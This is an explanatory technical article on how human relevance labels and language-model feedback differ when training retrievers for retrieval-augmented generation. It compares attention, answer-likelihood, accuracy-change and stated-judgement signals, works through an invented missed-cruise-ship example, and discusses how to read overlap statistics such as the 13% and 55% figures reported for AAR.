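# How people and language models differ on which documents are useful, and what this means for training on model feedback

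## What makes a document useful, and to whom

Information retrieval is the field of computer science concerned with finding the few texts in a large collection that meet the need expressed in a query. The system that finds them is called a retriever. For most of the field's history, people read the retrieved texts themselves. Now a language model often reads them first and writes an answer for the person who asked. Developers have long trained retrievers on human labels, which record the documents that people judged relevant or useful. They can now use feedback from a language model instead, usually at lower cost. But people and models often choose different documents, and whether developers should switch depends on the reasons for those differences.

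*Augmentation-Adapted Retriever Improves Generalization of Language Models as Generic Plug-In* (Yu, Xiong and colleagues, 2023) discusses the search query "what happens if you miss your cruise ship". A person marked as useful a passage that tells the traveller to go into the cruise terminal and talk to the port agents, who are in contact with the ship and can help decide what to do next. Flan-T5, a small language model, gave the highest average attention (the weights with which a model draws on different parts of its input) to a different retrieved passage, which explains that the cruise line does not pay to get passengers to the next port, so travellers must cover their own travel, hotel and meals.

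Both choices are defensible. Someone on the quay needs the port agents, but "what happens" can also mean "what will this cost me". Yu and colleagues think passages like the one about costs help a model by giving it another angle on the question, and they report that human and model selections have few documents in common. They also warn that attention may go to readable rather than informative text, so the example alone doesn't show whether Flan-T5 needed the passage about costs or merely processed it easily.

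### The model that reads

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a language model answers a question using documents retrieved for it. The term comes from *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis, Perez and colleagues, 2020). Their retriever searched 21 million 100-word passages of Wikipedia, and a text generator called BART then wrote the answer from the question and the retrieved passages. BART is the reading model in this system, meaning the language model that receives the documents and writes the answer. Some facts can be stored in the reading model's parameters and others in the collection, where a developer can update them by replacing the text.

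Lewis and colleagues computed the probability of an answer by summing over the retrieved passages:

$$p(a\mid q)\approx\sum_{d\in D_k} p_\eta(d\mid q)\;p_\theta(a\mid q,d)$$

Here $q$ is the question, $a$ the answer and $D_k$ the set of the $k$ highest-ranked passages. The retriever gives passage $d$ the probability $p_\eta(d\mid q)$, and the reading model gives the answer the probability $p_\theta(a\mid q,d)$ after reading $d$. Training raises $p(a\mid q)$ for answers known to be correct. The retriever therefore learns to give a higher probability to passages that make the correct answer more likely than other passages do, even though nobody has labelled those passages as useful. This is already a form of model feedback, although the retriever had first been trained on labelled examples to find passages containing answers.

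On Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries, the system correctly answered 11.8% of the questions for which no retrieved passage contained the answer. A system that can only copy answers from passages would score zero on these questions. The reading model also has its own knowledge, and a passage that contains only a clue can sometimes be useful enough.

### How a retriever learns what to rank high

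Karpukhin, Oğuz and colleagues had described that retriever, which consists of two neural networks, in *Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering* (2020). One network turns the query into a vector, a list of 768 numbers, and the other does the same for each passage. A passage's score is the dot product of the two vectors, computed by multiplying them number by number and adding up the results. Passage vectors do not depend on the query, so the system can compute all 21 million in advance and look up the best matches when a query arrives. Older retrievers match keywords, whereas a dense retriever can connect "bad guy" in a question with "villain" in a passage if training has placed the two close together.

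Each training example has a query, a passage to rank high (the positive) and several to rank low (the negatives). The standard loss, which is the quantity that training tries to make small, is InfoNCE. It comes from van den Oord, Li and Vinyals (2018), in *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding*, who used it on speech, images and text. For one query it reads:

$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\frac{\exp\big(s(q,d^{+})/\tau\big)}{\exp\big(s(q,d^{+})/\tau\big)+\sum_{j=1}^{n}\exp\big(s(q,d_j^{-})/\tau\big)}$$

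In this formula, $q$ is the query, $d^{+}$ is the positive, and $d_1^{-},\dots,d_n^{-}$ are the $n$ negatives. The score $s(q,d)$ is either the dot product or the cosine similarity, which is the dot product after scaling both vectors to length one. The functions $\exp$ and $\log$ are the exponential and the natural logarithm. The temperature $\tau$ is a positive number that controls how strongly differences in score affect the loss. *When Softmax Fails at the Top* (2026) includes $\tau$ in the loss; Karpukhin and colleagues omit it, which is equivalent to setting it to 1. The fraction is the positive's share of the total, so the loss approaches zero as that share approaches one.

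In an invented example with $\tau=1$, the port-agents passage scores 2, the who-pays passage 1 and the packing list 0, which gives them shares of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If the port-agents passage is the positive, the loss is 0.41. The next training step raises its score and pushes the other two down in proportion to their shares, so it pushes the who-pays passage down almost three times as hard as the packing list. If the positive is instead the model's choice, the who-pays passage, the same scores give a loss of 1.41, and the step pushes the port-agents passage down the most.

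Van den Oord and colleagues also showed that, with negatives drawn at random, the loss is lowest when $\exp(s(q,d)/\tau)$ is proportional to $p(d\mid q)/p(d)$. That ratio is how often $d$ appears as a positive for this query, relative to how often it appears overall. Because nothing in the loss refers to topic, truth or usefulness, the retriever learns to approximate how the people or systems that supplied the positives tend to choose documents.

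Choosing negatives takes more guesswork, because datasets seldom list passages that someone read and rejected. Karpukhin and colleagues treat every unmarked passage as irrelevant by default. For negatives, their best model used the positives of other queries in the same training batch, plus one passage per query that keyword search ranked high although it lacked the answer. A passage like this, which looks relevant but is used as a negative, is called a hard negative. Yu and colleagues take theirs from the retriever's own top 100 results, excluding the positives. By the arithmetic above, training pushes hardest against these passages, which helps if they really are useless but does harm otherwise. The who-pays passage would be an obvious candidate for a hard negative, because it is on topic and the person did not mark it.

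### Where human labels come from

The cruise query comes from MS MARCO, a dataset that Microsoft built from questions people had typed into its search engine, Bing (Bajaj, Campos and colleagues, 2016). For each question, crowdsourced editors saw about ten passages that Bing had found, in ranked order. They wrote an answer using only those passages and marked the ones they had used. A mark therefore records that one editor found the passage useful for writing an answer, not just that the passage was about the question, which makes it something like a usefulness label. But the editor had not missed a ship, and a passage that helped the editor write an answer may not help someone who has.

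Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2025) report in *Leveraging LLMs for Utility-Focused Annotation* that the part of MS MARCO that developers use to train retrievers has about 503,000 training queries and 8.8 million passages, with an average of 1.1 marked passages per query. For a typical query, then, an editor picked one passage and passed over perhaps nine, and nobody checked the rest of the collection. Bajaj and colleagues did not ask editors to mark every passage that contained an answer, and they call the labels incomplete and say that other passages in the collection probably contain answers too.

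*KILT* (Petroni, Piktus and colleagues, 2020) roughly measures that kind of gap for a different set of labels. It combines eleven datasets for question answering, fact checking, dialogue and similar tasks, all linked to one copy of Wikipedia from August 2019. Its provenance labels mark the Wikipedia text that holds the evidence for a given output. Each question from Natural Questions originally came with a single page, but Petroni and colleagues suspected that other pages would often do just as well. For the development and test questions, they paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, to judge whether passages proposed by several retrieval systems held enough evidence to answer the question. A passage became a label if at least two of three workers accepted it. The average number of pages per question rose from 1 to 1.57, so more than a third of the pages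 in the enlarged set had been missing from the original labels.

Agreement among the workers was low, with an average Cohen's kappa of 0.3 on Natural Questions and 0.1 on ELI5, a set of questions that call for long explanations. A kappa of 0 means that two judges agree only as often as they would by chance, and 1 means that they always agree. Requiring two votes out of three removes some of the noise, but at 0.1 a different group of workers could easily have produced different labels. The labels also depend on which passages the workers saw. Apart from the original pages, they saw only passages whose wording overlapped with a reference answer by at least 10%, so a passage that supplied helpful background in words the answer does not use had little chance of being labeled useful.

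### Relevance and utility

Zhang and colleagues describe relevance as "aboutness", or how a document's topic relates to the query, and utility as the document's value to whoever is using it. Information scientists drew this distinction decades ago. Saracevic (2007), reviewing some thirty years of work on relevance, treats it in the broad sense as a relation between information and a context along some property, such as topicality or utility. In 1975, Saracevic had already reduced the many competing definitions to a template in which relevance is the degree of some correspondence, fit or utility between a document and a request, as judged by someone who may be the user or a specialist.

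In *Relevance*, Mizzaro (1997) divides what a searcher wants into topic, task and context. For someone writing a survey of a field, the field is the topic and writing the survey is the task. The context includes the papers the writer already knows, which are not worth retrieving however well they match. A document can also become relevant later, once the user has learned enough to understand it. Mizzaro observes that retrieval research usually concentrated on topic and left the rest aside.

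These old points carry over to language models with little change. Zhang, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Specific Utility for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, define the utility of a passage $d$ for a reading model $\mathcal{M}$ on a query $q$ as

$$u(d;\mathcal{M},q)=\mathrm{Acc}\big(\mathcal{M}(q,d)\big)-\mathrm{Acc}\big(\mathcal{M}(q,\varnothing)\big)$$

where $\mathcal{M}(q,d)$ is the model's answer when it has the passage and $\mathcal{M}(q,\varnothing)$ its answer with no passage at all. $\mathrm{Acc}$ is 1 if the response contains a reference answer and 0 if it does not. This is measured utility, and for a single pair of answers it can only be 1, 0 or −1. To reach 1, the passage must bear on the query, the model must lack the knowledge to answer unaided, and it must be able to make use of what the passage offers. Mizzaro's already-known paper and not-yet-understandable paper both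 score zero.

If a model can answer a question from its own parameters, no passage can have positive utility for it, including the passage an editor marked. The editor's label is still correct, because the passage does answer the question.

The definition has limits, some of which Zhang and colleagues point out. It tests one passage at a time, so it misses pairs that help only together. It counts only correctness, so a passage that lets a reader check a claim's source earns no credit. It also still relies on a human standard, because somebody has to supply the reference answer. If the reference answer to the cruise question is about port agents, the passage about who pays gets no credit, however much attention it drew, unless it leads the model to mention them.

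### Predicting what helps a person, or finding what helps a model

A developer might ask a language model to assess a document for either of two reasons, and a disagreement between the model and people means something different in each case.

One purpose of judging a document's usefulness is to predict whether it would help a person. Researchers compare retrievers on a test collection, a fixed set of queries, documents and labels, and have traditionally paid human assessors to supply the labels. *Perspectives on Large Language Models for Relevance Judgment* (Faggioli, Dietz and colleagues, 2023) describes a range of ways to share that work with a language model, from people judging without help, to people checking the model's suggestions, to the model judging alone. A language model that grades or selects documents is a judge model. When it replaces an assessor, it still has to judge what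 a person needs, and it is wrong if it misreads that need. The paper gives the example query "do lemons cure cancer?" A page that recommends lemons as a treatment matches the topic perfectly, but an assessor should reject it because the claim is unlikely to be true. A judge model that accepts the page has made a mistake, even if the page was easy for a model to use.

In that case, the standard is the person's need, and the recorded label is only evidence of it. MS MARCO has about one passage per query marked as relevant, so a judge model that accepts an unmarked passage may well have found a good answer that no editor saw. Someone has to read the passage to tell whether the disagreement is an error.

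The other purpose is to find out what helps the model. Zhang, Bi and colleagues describe this as a shift from utility to users towards utility to language models, since in RAG the retrieved text goes to the model. Yu and colleagues had the same aim when they trained a retriever partly on the passages that Flan-T5 attended to. For this purpose, the model's choices don't have to match an editor's. If they differ, the model may already have had the fact the editor was looking for, or background may help it more than a direct answer. The signal may also be poor.

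Suppose a model chooses the passage about who pays over the one about port agents. In a test collection for human searchers, that choice counts against the model unless a second look shows that travellers would want the passage too. Someone building a RAG system can treat the choice as a hypothesis about which passage is more useful to the reading model, and can easily test it by giving that model each passage in turn and comparing the answers.

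## Four ways to get a usefulness signal from a language model

The most direct way to find out which passages help a model is to give it each one in turn and compare its answers. This takes many runs of the model and requires a known correct answer. Researchers also use three other signals: how much attention the model gives each passage, the probability it assigns to a known answer, and its judgment when asked which passages are useful. The four signals can give different results even for the same model.

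An invented example, with invented scores, shows how. Someone asks who pays for the trip to the next port if they miss their cruise ship, and the reference answer is "the passenger". Without any passages, the reading model wrongly answers "the cruise line". The retriever then supplies three passages. The port-agents passage is on topic and easy to read but has nothing about costs. The who-pays passage explains plainly that passengers have to pay for the trip themselves. The third passage is a clause from a ticket contract, which makes "the passenger" responsible for the cost in one long legal sentence that also lists what the carrier pays for.

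### Attention

A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each new token it combines information from the tokens it has read, giving some more weight than others:

$$\tilde\alpha_{i,j}=\frac{\exp(\mathbf{Q}_i^{\top}\mathbf{K}_j)}{\sum_m \exp(\mathbf{Q}_i^{\top}\mathbf{K}_m)}$$

Here $\mathbf{Q}_i$ is a vector for the position the model is working on, $\mathbf{K}_j$ is a vector for token $j$, and their dot product measures how well the two match. The model then multiplies a third set of vectors, the values $\mathbf{V}_j$, by these weights and adds up the results. Many units called attention heads do this in parallel in every layer. Each passage therefore has many weights, and the simplest usefulness score is their average.

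Izacard and Grave (2020), in *Distilling Knowledge from Reader to Retriever for Question Answering*, trained retrievers on such scores. Their reading model had two halves. An encoder read each passage separately, together with the question, and a decoder then wrote the answer while drawing on all the passages at once. The weights that link the decoder to the encoder's output are called cross-attention. Yu and colleagues used the same design for their Augmentation-Adapted Retriever (AAR) and scored passage $d$ as

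$$S(d)=\frac{1}{L\,H\,T}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\sum_{t\in d\oplus q} A^{(l,h)}_{t}$$

where $L$ is the number of layers, $H$ the number of heads, $T$ the number of tokens in the passage and question together, and $A^{(l,h)}_t$ the cross-attention from the first decoder token to input token $t$. For each query they scored ten retrieved passages with the smallest version of Flan-T5 they used, which has 250 million parameters, and took the top two as the model's choices.

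Scoring passages by attention takes little compute, because one run of the model scores them all, and reading the attention weights this way requires no reference answer. It does require access to the model's internals, which companies that sell models through an interface rarely provide.

There is decent evidence that attention weights carry some information about usefulness. Izacard and Grave retrieved 100 passages per question. Their model's answers matched a reference answer 48.2% of the time when it read all 100, 42.9% when it read only the retriever's top ten, and 46.8% when it read only the ten that had received the most attention. Choosing by attention therefore avoided nearly three quarters of the drop seen with the retriever's top ten.

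But a high attention weight doesn't always mean a large contribution. Izacard, Lewis and colleagues (2022), in *Atlas*, point out that a token's effect also depends on the length of its value vector. They multiplied each weight by that length and got slightly better results. Such a correction can't address Yu and colleagues' worry that models attend to readable text rather than informative text. Suppose that in the cruise example, the port-agents passage gets 45% of the attention, the who-pays passage 35% and the contract 20%. The port-agents passage is then chosen, even though it's the only one that doesn't answer the question.

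Most current language models are decoder-only, meaning they have no separate encoder. Yu and colleagues avoided using them as a source of labels because separating out each document's share of the attention was tedious. *Unveiling the Magic* (2024) instead uses the attention between the answer's tokens and each document. A newer approach puts the documents first in the prompt and the query last, then adds up the attention from the query's tokens to each document. *HeadRank* (2026) explains that these attention weights are available as soon as the model has read the prompt, so it doesn't have to generate any text.

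Some of the attention weight falls on punctuation and other meaningless tokens, whatever the query is. *ReAttn* (2026) describes a common remedy of running the prompt again with "N/A" in place of the query and subtracting the resulting scores. Leaving out most of the attention heads also helps. *How Calibration Content Shapes Attention-Based Reranking* (2026) uses only eight heads per model, chosen with 128 questions, and *Contrastive Retrieval Heads for Improved Attention-Based Reranking* (2025) reports better rankings from heads that attend to relevant documents rather than irrelevant ones. These methods aim to rank documents by relevance, though, so it's unclear how much they would improve the match with measured utility.

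### Answer likelihood

A language model gives a probability to every possible next token. Multiplying these probabilities along a given answer yields the probability of the whole answer, without the model having to write it. Shi, Min and colleagues (2023), in *REPLUG*, used this to train a retriever for models that they could reach only through an interface. The retriever fetches a set $\mathcal{D}'$ of 20 documents for an input $x$, and the model reads them one at a time. Each document then gets the weight

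$$Q(d\mid x,y)=\frac{\exp\big(P_{LM}(y\mid d,x)/\beta\big)}{\sum_{d'\in\mathcal{D}'}\exp\big(P_{LM}(y\mid d',x)/\beta\big)}$$

where $y$ is the correct output, $P_{LM}(y\mid d,x)$ is its probability after the model has read $d$, and $\beta$ is a temperature, which they set to 0.1. This way of turning scores into shares that add up to one is called a softmax. The retriever's similarity scores $s(d,x)$ go through a softmax as well, with temperature $\gamma$, giving a second distribution $P_R(d\mid x)$. Training then makes the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two as small as possible:

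$$\mathcal{L}=\frac{1}{|\mathcal{B}|}\sum_{x\in\mathcal{B}}\;\sum_{d\in\mathcal{D}'}P_R(d\mid x)\,\log\frac{P_R(d\mid x)}{Q(d\mid x,y)}$$

Here $\mathcal{B}$ is a batch of training inputs. The loss is zero when the distributions match, and it grows fastest when the retriever puts a lot of weight on a document that $Q$ gives almost no weight. Only the retriever changes during training. Its document vectors go out of date as it learns, so Shi and colleagues recomputed them every 3,000 steps.

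Suppose the probability of "the passenger" is 0.05 after the port-agents passage, 0.30 after the who-pays passage and 0.45 after the contract. With $\beta=0.1$, the weights are 0.01, 0.18 and 0.81. A retriever that gives the three passages 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 has a loss of 2.17. If training changes these to 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, the loss drops to 0.17. The contract gets the largest weight partly because it contains the exact phrase "the passenger". After the plainer who-pays passage, the model tends to begin with "You do", which is just as correct but doesn't raise the probability of the reference answer.

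*Atlas* has a version of this signal that applies the softmax to the logarithm of the probability, which makes a document's weight its share of the total probability. In the example, the weights are 0.06, 0.38 and 0.56, so the who-pays passage loses by much less. Izacard and colleagues warn that for long outputs the scores may vary little from one document to the next. REPLUG's formula is especially prone to this problem, because the probability of a long text is close to zero whichever document the model has read. Unless an implementation rescales the probabilities, for instance by averaging over tokens, all documents get nearly the same weight.

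The method needs a known correct output. Shi and colleagues avoided labelling by cutting 800,000 stretches of ordinary text in half, using the first 128 tokens as the query and the next 128 as the output to predict. But this measures which documents help a model continue a text. To measure which ones help it answer questions, somebody has to write the answers. The method also takes a lot of computation. With 20 documents per query, one pass through that training set means scoring 16 million pairs. Shi and colleagues scored them with a 6.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3, and Yu and colleagues consider the need for a model of that size a drawback.

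Likelihood also compares documents only with one another. The weights always add up to one, so some document gets the highest weight even if the model could already answer without them or none of them helped.

### Change in answer accuracy

Measured utility, $u=\mathrm{Acc}(q,d)-\mathrm{Acc}(q,\varnothing)$, avoids that problem by subtracting the model's unaided accuracy. To label the passages for one question, Zhang, Bi and colleagues have the model answer once with no passage and once with each of 20 retrieved passages. They turn off random sampling so that chance differences between answers aren't mistaken for an effect of the passage.

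In the example, the model still answers "the cruise line" after the port-agents passage. After the who-pays passage it writes "You do, because the cost falls on the passenger", which counts as correct because it contains the reference answer. With the contract, "the passenger" has a probability of 0.45 and "the carrier" has 0.50, so the model writes "the carrier". The who-pays passage therefore has a utility of 1 and the other two have 0, even though the contract gave the reference answer its highest likelihood.

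This is the only one of the four signals that directly measures whether a passage turns a wrong answer into a right one, which is what a developer usually wants. But it is coarse, because many passages tie at zero and answers are marked by matching strings of text. This crude method could accept a wrong answer such as "the passenger pays nothing" and reject a right one such as "the traveller". Zhang, Bi and colleagues restrict themselves to factual questions for this reason. They also had the language model Qwen3-32B shorten MS MARCO's full-sentence reference answers, so any mistakes it made became part of the marking standard.

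*Evaluating Retrieval Quality in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Salemi and Zamani, 2024) also gives the model one document at a time and scores the answer, but it does not subtract the model's score without a document. The subtraction doesn't change how the documents for a single question rank, because it takes the same amount off each score, but it matters a great deal for labels. If the model already knows an answer, this method can mark all 20 passages as useful, while measured utility marks none. The method also works with graded scores, such as the share of words an answer has in common with the reference, which separate good passages from poor ones more finely.

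Reading documents one at a time takes less computation than reading them together. Attention computation grows with the square of the input's length, so it is on the order of $k^2$ for $k$ documents read together, but only $k$ when they are read separately. With 50 documents per question, Salemi and Zamani found that scoring single documents was about 2.5 times faster on average than running the whole system. For agents that search several times before answering, *Agentic-R* (2026) combines the correctness of the final answer with a relevance score for each passage.

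### Stated judgement

A developer can also ask the model directly which passages are useful, as Zhang, Tang and colleagues do with a chain of prompts. The model first gets up to 16 passages at a time and selects those relevant to the question. It then writes a short draft answer from the selected passages. Finally, given the draft, it either selects the passages useful for producing that answer or ranks them all by usefulness. If it ranks them, Zhang, Tang and colleagues keep the top 10%.

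The later steps are much stricter than the first. Qwen-2.5-32B kept an average of 6.2 passages per query as relevant, then 2.9 as useful, or 1.0 when ranking with the cutoff. The smaller Llama-3.1-8B kept 13.8, 7.7 and 1.2. The method needs no human-written answers, so it also works for questions that have no short answer to match. But a bad draft can spoil every later step, because the model will look for passages that support the draft.

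In the cruise example, the model rates all three passages as relevant and drafts "The passenger pays." It then selects the contract and the who-pays passage, ranking the contract higher because it states the rule most fully. That ranking is reasonable as a judgement of the text, but the same model answered wrongly when given only the contract. Recognising that a passage supports an answer is easier than extracting the answer from it, so a stated judgement can overrate passages that the model cannot use on their own.

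Zhang, Bi and colleagues tried to tie the judgement more closely to the model's needs by specifying in the prompt that the information should be new, "not part of your pre-existing knowledge". This requires the model to identify what it has already learned, and the results suggest that it often can't. Models tended to answer better from passages selected by a stronger model than from their own selections. Zhang, Bi and colleagues conclude, plausibly, that the judgements mostly capture general usefulness.

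Even a judgement that people agree with may not lead to better answers. *Assessing the Downstream Utility of Evidence-Aware Retrieval in RAG* (Ghosh, Mukhopadhyay and Chatterjee, 2026) split passages into separate claims and used GPT-4.1 to grade from 0 to 3 how well they support an answer. Human annotators confirmed that filtering by this grade tended to keep the passages with useful evidence. Two other models then scored the answers written from the filtered passages. Qwen's scores showed an improvement, while Claude's showed essentially none.

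For 20 passages, the requirements compare as follows. The last column gives the choices in the invented example.

| Signal | Needs a known answer? | Access needed | Runs of the model | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | No | Internal weights | 1, or 2 with an "N/A" query | Port agents |
| Answer likelihood | Yes, unless a draft replaces it | Token probabilities | 20, without writing | Contract |
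| Change in accuracy | Yes | Written answers | 21 | Who pays |
| Stated judgement | No | Written answers | 4 | Contract and who pays |

### How well the cheaper signals match measured utility

Someone with reference answers can measure utility directly and use the other signals only to save time. Without reference answers, it matters how closely the other signals match measured utility. Zhang, Bi and colleagues tested this with a benchmark called SpecUBench, which covers four reading models and six datasets of factual questions and claims. Each method ranks the top 20 passages that the BGE-M3 retriever returns for a query. The correct choices are the passages with positive measured utility for the reading model in question.

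The score is normalised discounted cumulative gain over the top five places, or NDCG@5. It rewards a ranking for putting useful passages near the top:

$$\mathrm{DCG@5}=\sum_{i=1}^{5}\frac{g_i}{\log_2(i+1)},\qquad \mathrm{NDCG@5}=\frac{\mathrm{DCG@5}}{\text{DCG@5 of the best possible ranking}}$$

Here $g_i$ is 1 if the passage in place $i$ is useful and 0 if not. With a single useful passage, the score is 1 if it comes first, 0.63 if it comes second, 0.39 if it comes fifth and 0 if it comes lower. In the cruise example, attention, likelihood and stated ranking all put the who-pays passage second, so each would get 0.63, even though they disagree about what should come first. Zhang, Bi and colleagues multiply the scores by 100. These are their overall results:

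| Ranking method | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-14B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retriever's original order | 52.3 | 52.1 | 50.7 | 51.2 |
| Attention | 38.2 | 44.5 | – | – |
| Likelihood of a draft answer | 61.3 | 63.8 | 64.3 | 62.7 |
| Stated ranking, no draft | 58.9 | 63.8 | 64.5 | 63.2 |
| Stated ranking with a draft | 60.4 | 64.6 | 65.2 | 64.0 |

Ranking passages by attention did worse than leaving them in their original order, on both models with results. This seems to contradict Izacard and Grave's experiment, where choosing by attention clearly beat the retriever, but the two experiments differ in several ways. Izacard and Grave had trained their reading model to answer questions from retrieved passages, and they tested how well the ten chosen passages worked together, whereas SpecUBench scores each passage separately. BGE-M3 is also a newer retriever and probably harder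 to beat. Zhang, Bi and colleagues' attention method, for which they cite *Atlas*, averages over all heads, so a few well-chosen heads might still do better. Even so, a developer should check raw attention from a general-purpose model before using it as a usefulness label.

For Qwen3-8B, stated ranking with a draft beats likelihood by less than a point overall, but the gap varies a lot between datasets. On FEVER, a set of claims to verify, likelihood scores 83.0 and stated ranking 77.8. On the factual part of MS MARCO, likelihood scores 52.4, below both stated ranking (60.0) and the retriever (55.3).

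The draft answer probably explains much of this. In SpecUBench, likelihood is the probability of an answer the model drafted from the 20 candidates, not of the reference answer. If the draft is wrong, the passages that make it more probable are misleading. Likelihood did best on TriviaQA, where the models' answers are usually right, so Zhang, Bi and colleagues suggest that it depends more on a good draft than stated ranking does. Shi and colleagues always had the true output, so these scores are weak evidence of how well their original method recovers measured utility.

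SpecUBench also leaves out every query for which no candidate is useful, including all the questions a model can answer unaided. On TriviaQA, that applies to about 59% of questions for Qwen3-8B. The scores therefore measure how well a method finds a useful passage when there is one, but not whether it detects that there is none. The models tended to select passages even when none had positive utility, especially when they were given all the candidates together.

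### Passages that are useful only together

Suppose someone asks for the phone number of their ship's agent in Naples. One passage names the company that acts as agent, and another lists the phone numbers of local companies. Together they answer the question, but neither is enough alone, so each has a measured utility of 0 and a retriever may learn to rank both low. Duplicates cause the opposite mistake. Two copies of the passage about who pays each have a utility of 1, even though the second adds nothing.

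The benchmark results suggest that a better ranking score doesn't always lead to better answers. For Llama-3.1-8B, likelihood had a slightly higher NDCG@5 than stated ranking with a draft, but when the model answered from the top five passages, its accuracy was 58.4% with likelihood and 59.1% with stated ranking. Salemi and Zamani also found only a loose connection between the average single-document score for each question and the quality of the answer that the model wrote from all 50 documents. On Natural Questions, the rank correlation (Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical orderings and 0 for unrelated ones) was 0.53, and correlations fell as the number of documents rose.

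Testing every combination of passages is impractical, since 20 passages form more than a million different sets. In *Atlas*, Izacard and colleagues propose removing one passage at a time from the full set of $K$ and measuring how much less probable the correct answer becomes.

$$p(d_k)=\frac{1/p_{LM}(a\mid\mathcal{D}_K\setminus\{d_k\},q)}{\sum_{i=1}^{K}1/p_{LM}(a\mid\mathcal{D}_K\setminus\{d_i\},q)}$$

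The two Naples passages now score well. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the correct number has a probability of 0.8 with all three passages present and 0.1 when either Naples passage is missing. Each Naples passage then gets a weight of 0.47, and the irrelevant third passage gets 0.06. But if there are two copies of a sufficient passage, removing either one changes nothing, so both score as low as an irrelevant passage. Leave-one-out scoring also takes more compute, because the model has to read $K-1$ passages in each of its $K$ runs. Izacard and colleagues trained retrievers on leave-one-out scores, on attention and on single-document likelihood, and found that none of the three was consistently better than the others.

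A stated judgement can cover a whole set of documents at once. *OptiSet* (2026) has a model list the information a query requires, find passages for each item and then choose a set that covers them, with a separate prompt for removing repetition. Seeing all the candidates together also helped in SpecUBench, where Qwen3-8B selected useful passages with a draft answer to refer to. Its F1 score, which combines the share of its choices that were right with the share of the right passages it found, was 54.0 when it saw the candidates together and 46.1 when it saw them one by one. The chosen set is still only the model's opinion, but checking it takes just two answers from the reading model, one with the set and one without.

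## Measuring how far the two selections overlap

The simplest way to compare the passages that people and a model choose for the same queries is to count the choices they share. Yu and colleagues did this for AAR, their retriever trained partly on the passages that Flan-T5 attended to most. Flan-T5's choices overlapped with the human labels by about 13%, while the choices of different-sized Flan-T5 models overlapped with one another by over 55%. They concluded that people and models tend to favor different documents, and that feedback from one model should also suit other models.

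But both figures depend on how many passages each side selects and whether both sides choose from the same list, so an overlap of 13% could come from nearly random choices or fairly good agreement.

### Overlap, precision, recall and kappa

For one query, let $H$ be the set of passages that people marked and $M$ the set that the model selected. Three common measures are

$$\text{overlap}=\frac{|H\cap M|}{|H\cup M|},\qquad \text{precision}=\frac{|H\cap M|}{|M|},\qquad \text{recall}=\frac{|H\cap M|}{|H|}$$

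where $|H\cap M|$ is the number of passages in both sets and $|H\cup M|$ the number in at least one. This overlap is also known as the Jaccard index.

Suppose a retriever returns ten passages about missing a cruise ship. An editor marks only the passage about port agents, and the model selects that passage and the one about who pays. Together they chose two passages and agreed on one, so the overlap is 50%. Precision is also 50%, because the editor marked half of what the model selected, and recall is 100%, because the model selected everything the editor marked.

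Precision and recall treat the human labels as the right answers. Overlap treats the two sides alike, but it follows from the other two measures:

$$\frac{1}{\text{overlap}}=\frac{1}{\text{precision}}+\frac{1}{\text{recall}}-1$$

This holds for a single query and for totals over many queries. A reader can use it to calculate the overlap from studies that report only precision and recall.

None of these measures allows for luck. Cohen's kappa does:

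$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of passages on which the two sides make the same decision, to select or to leave out, and $p_e$ is the share they would agree on by chance, given how many each selects. In the example, the editor and the model disagree only about the who-pays passage, so $p_o$ is 0.9. Chance agreement is $0.1\times0.2+0.9\times0.8=0.74$, which gives a kappa of 0.62. This is the highest possible value when the model selects two passages and the editor selects one. If the model had still selected two passages but missed the port-agents one, the two sides would agree on seven passages out of ten, but kappa would be −0.15.

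### What an overlap of 13% means

In AAR, the human label usually marks a single passage per query, and the model's choices are the two passages with the most attention among the ten that the retriever returned. If exactly one passage is marked and it's always among the ten, the overlap for a query is 50% when the model's pair includes it and 0 when it doesn't. The average therefore can't exceed 50%, even if the model's pair always includes the marked passage. Two passages picked at random would include the marked one for 20% of queries, giving an average overlap of 10%.

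On these assumptions, an average of 13% means that Flan-T5's pair included the marked passage for 26% of queries. That is barely better than random, and kappa would be about 0.05. Agreement this low could mean that the model consistently favors other passages, or just that attention is a noisy signal.

An average overlap of 13% means something different if the marked passage is often missing from the ten. The editors chose from passages that Bing had found, whereas Flan-T5 chose from the results of a different retriever. When that retriever misses the marked passage, the overlap is zero whatever the model picks. The table shows what the 13% would imply in several cases. Random picks would include the marked passage 20% of the time in every row.

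| Queries with the marked passage among the ten | Highest possible overlap | Overlap by chance | How often the model picks the marked passage when it is there |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 50% | 10% | 26% |
| 80% | 40% | 8% | 33% |
| 60% | 30% | 6% | 43% |
| 40% | 20% | 4% | 65% |

Results for another retriever suggest which rows are plausible. Zhang, Tang and colleagues trained it on MS MARCO's human labels and measured a mean reciprocal rank of 38.6% over the top ten results. For this measure, each query scores 1 if its highest-ranked marked passage is in first place, 1/2 if it is in second, 1/3 if it is in third and so on, or 0 if the top ten contains no marked passage. The scores are then averaged. No query can score more than 1, so at least 38.6% of queries had a marked passage in the top ten. That share can hardly be much higher than 87.3%, which was the retriever's recall over the top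 fifty.

The bottom row is right only if the retriever ranked the marked passage first nearly every time it found it, which is unlikely. If AAR's retriever behaved similarly, the middle rows are the best guess. Flan-T5 would then have picked the marked passage about twice as often as chance, which shows some agreement but not strong agreement.

The calculation also makes two smaller assumptions. It assumes that each query has exactly one marked passage, although the average in MS MARCO is 1.1, and that the overlap is averaged query by query. If the overlap were instead the total number of shared passages divided by the total number of distinct ones, 13% would mean that the model picked the marked passage for about 35% of queries, and random picking would give an overlap of about 7%.

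### What an overlap of 55% means

When two models each pick two passages from the same ten, there are 45 possible pairs. If both pick at random, they choose the same pair with probability 1/45 and share exactly one passage with probability 16/45. Sharing one passage gives an overlap of 1/3, because there are three distinct passages in total. The average overlap by chance is therefore

$$\frac{1}{45}\times1+\frac{16}{45}\times\frac13\approx14\%$$

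The observed figure is far higher. Two models would reach about 55% if they chose the same pair of passages for a third of queries and had one passage in common for the rest. Models of different sizes consistently favour many of the same passages, so Flan-T5's attention is not just noise.

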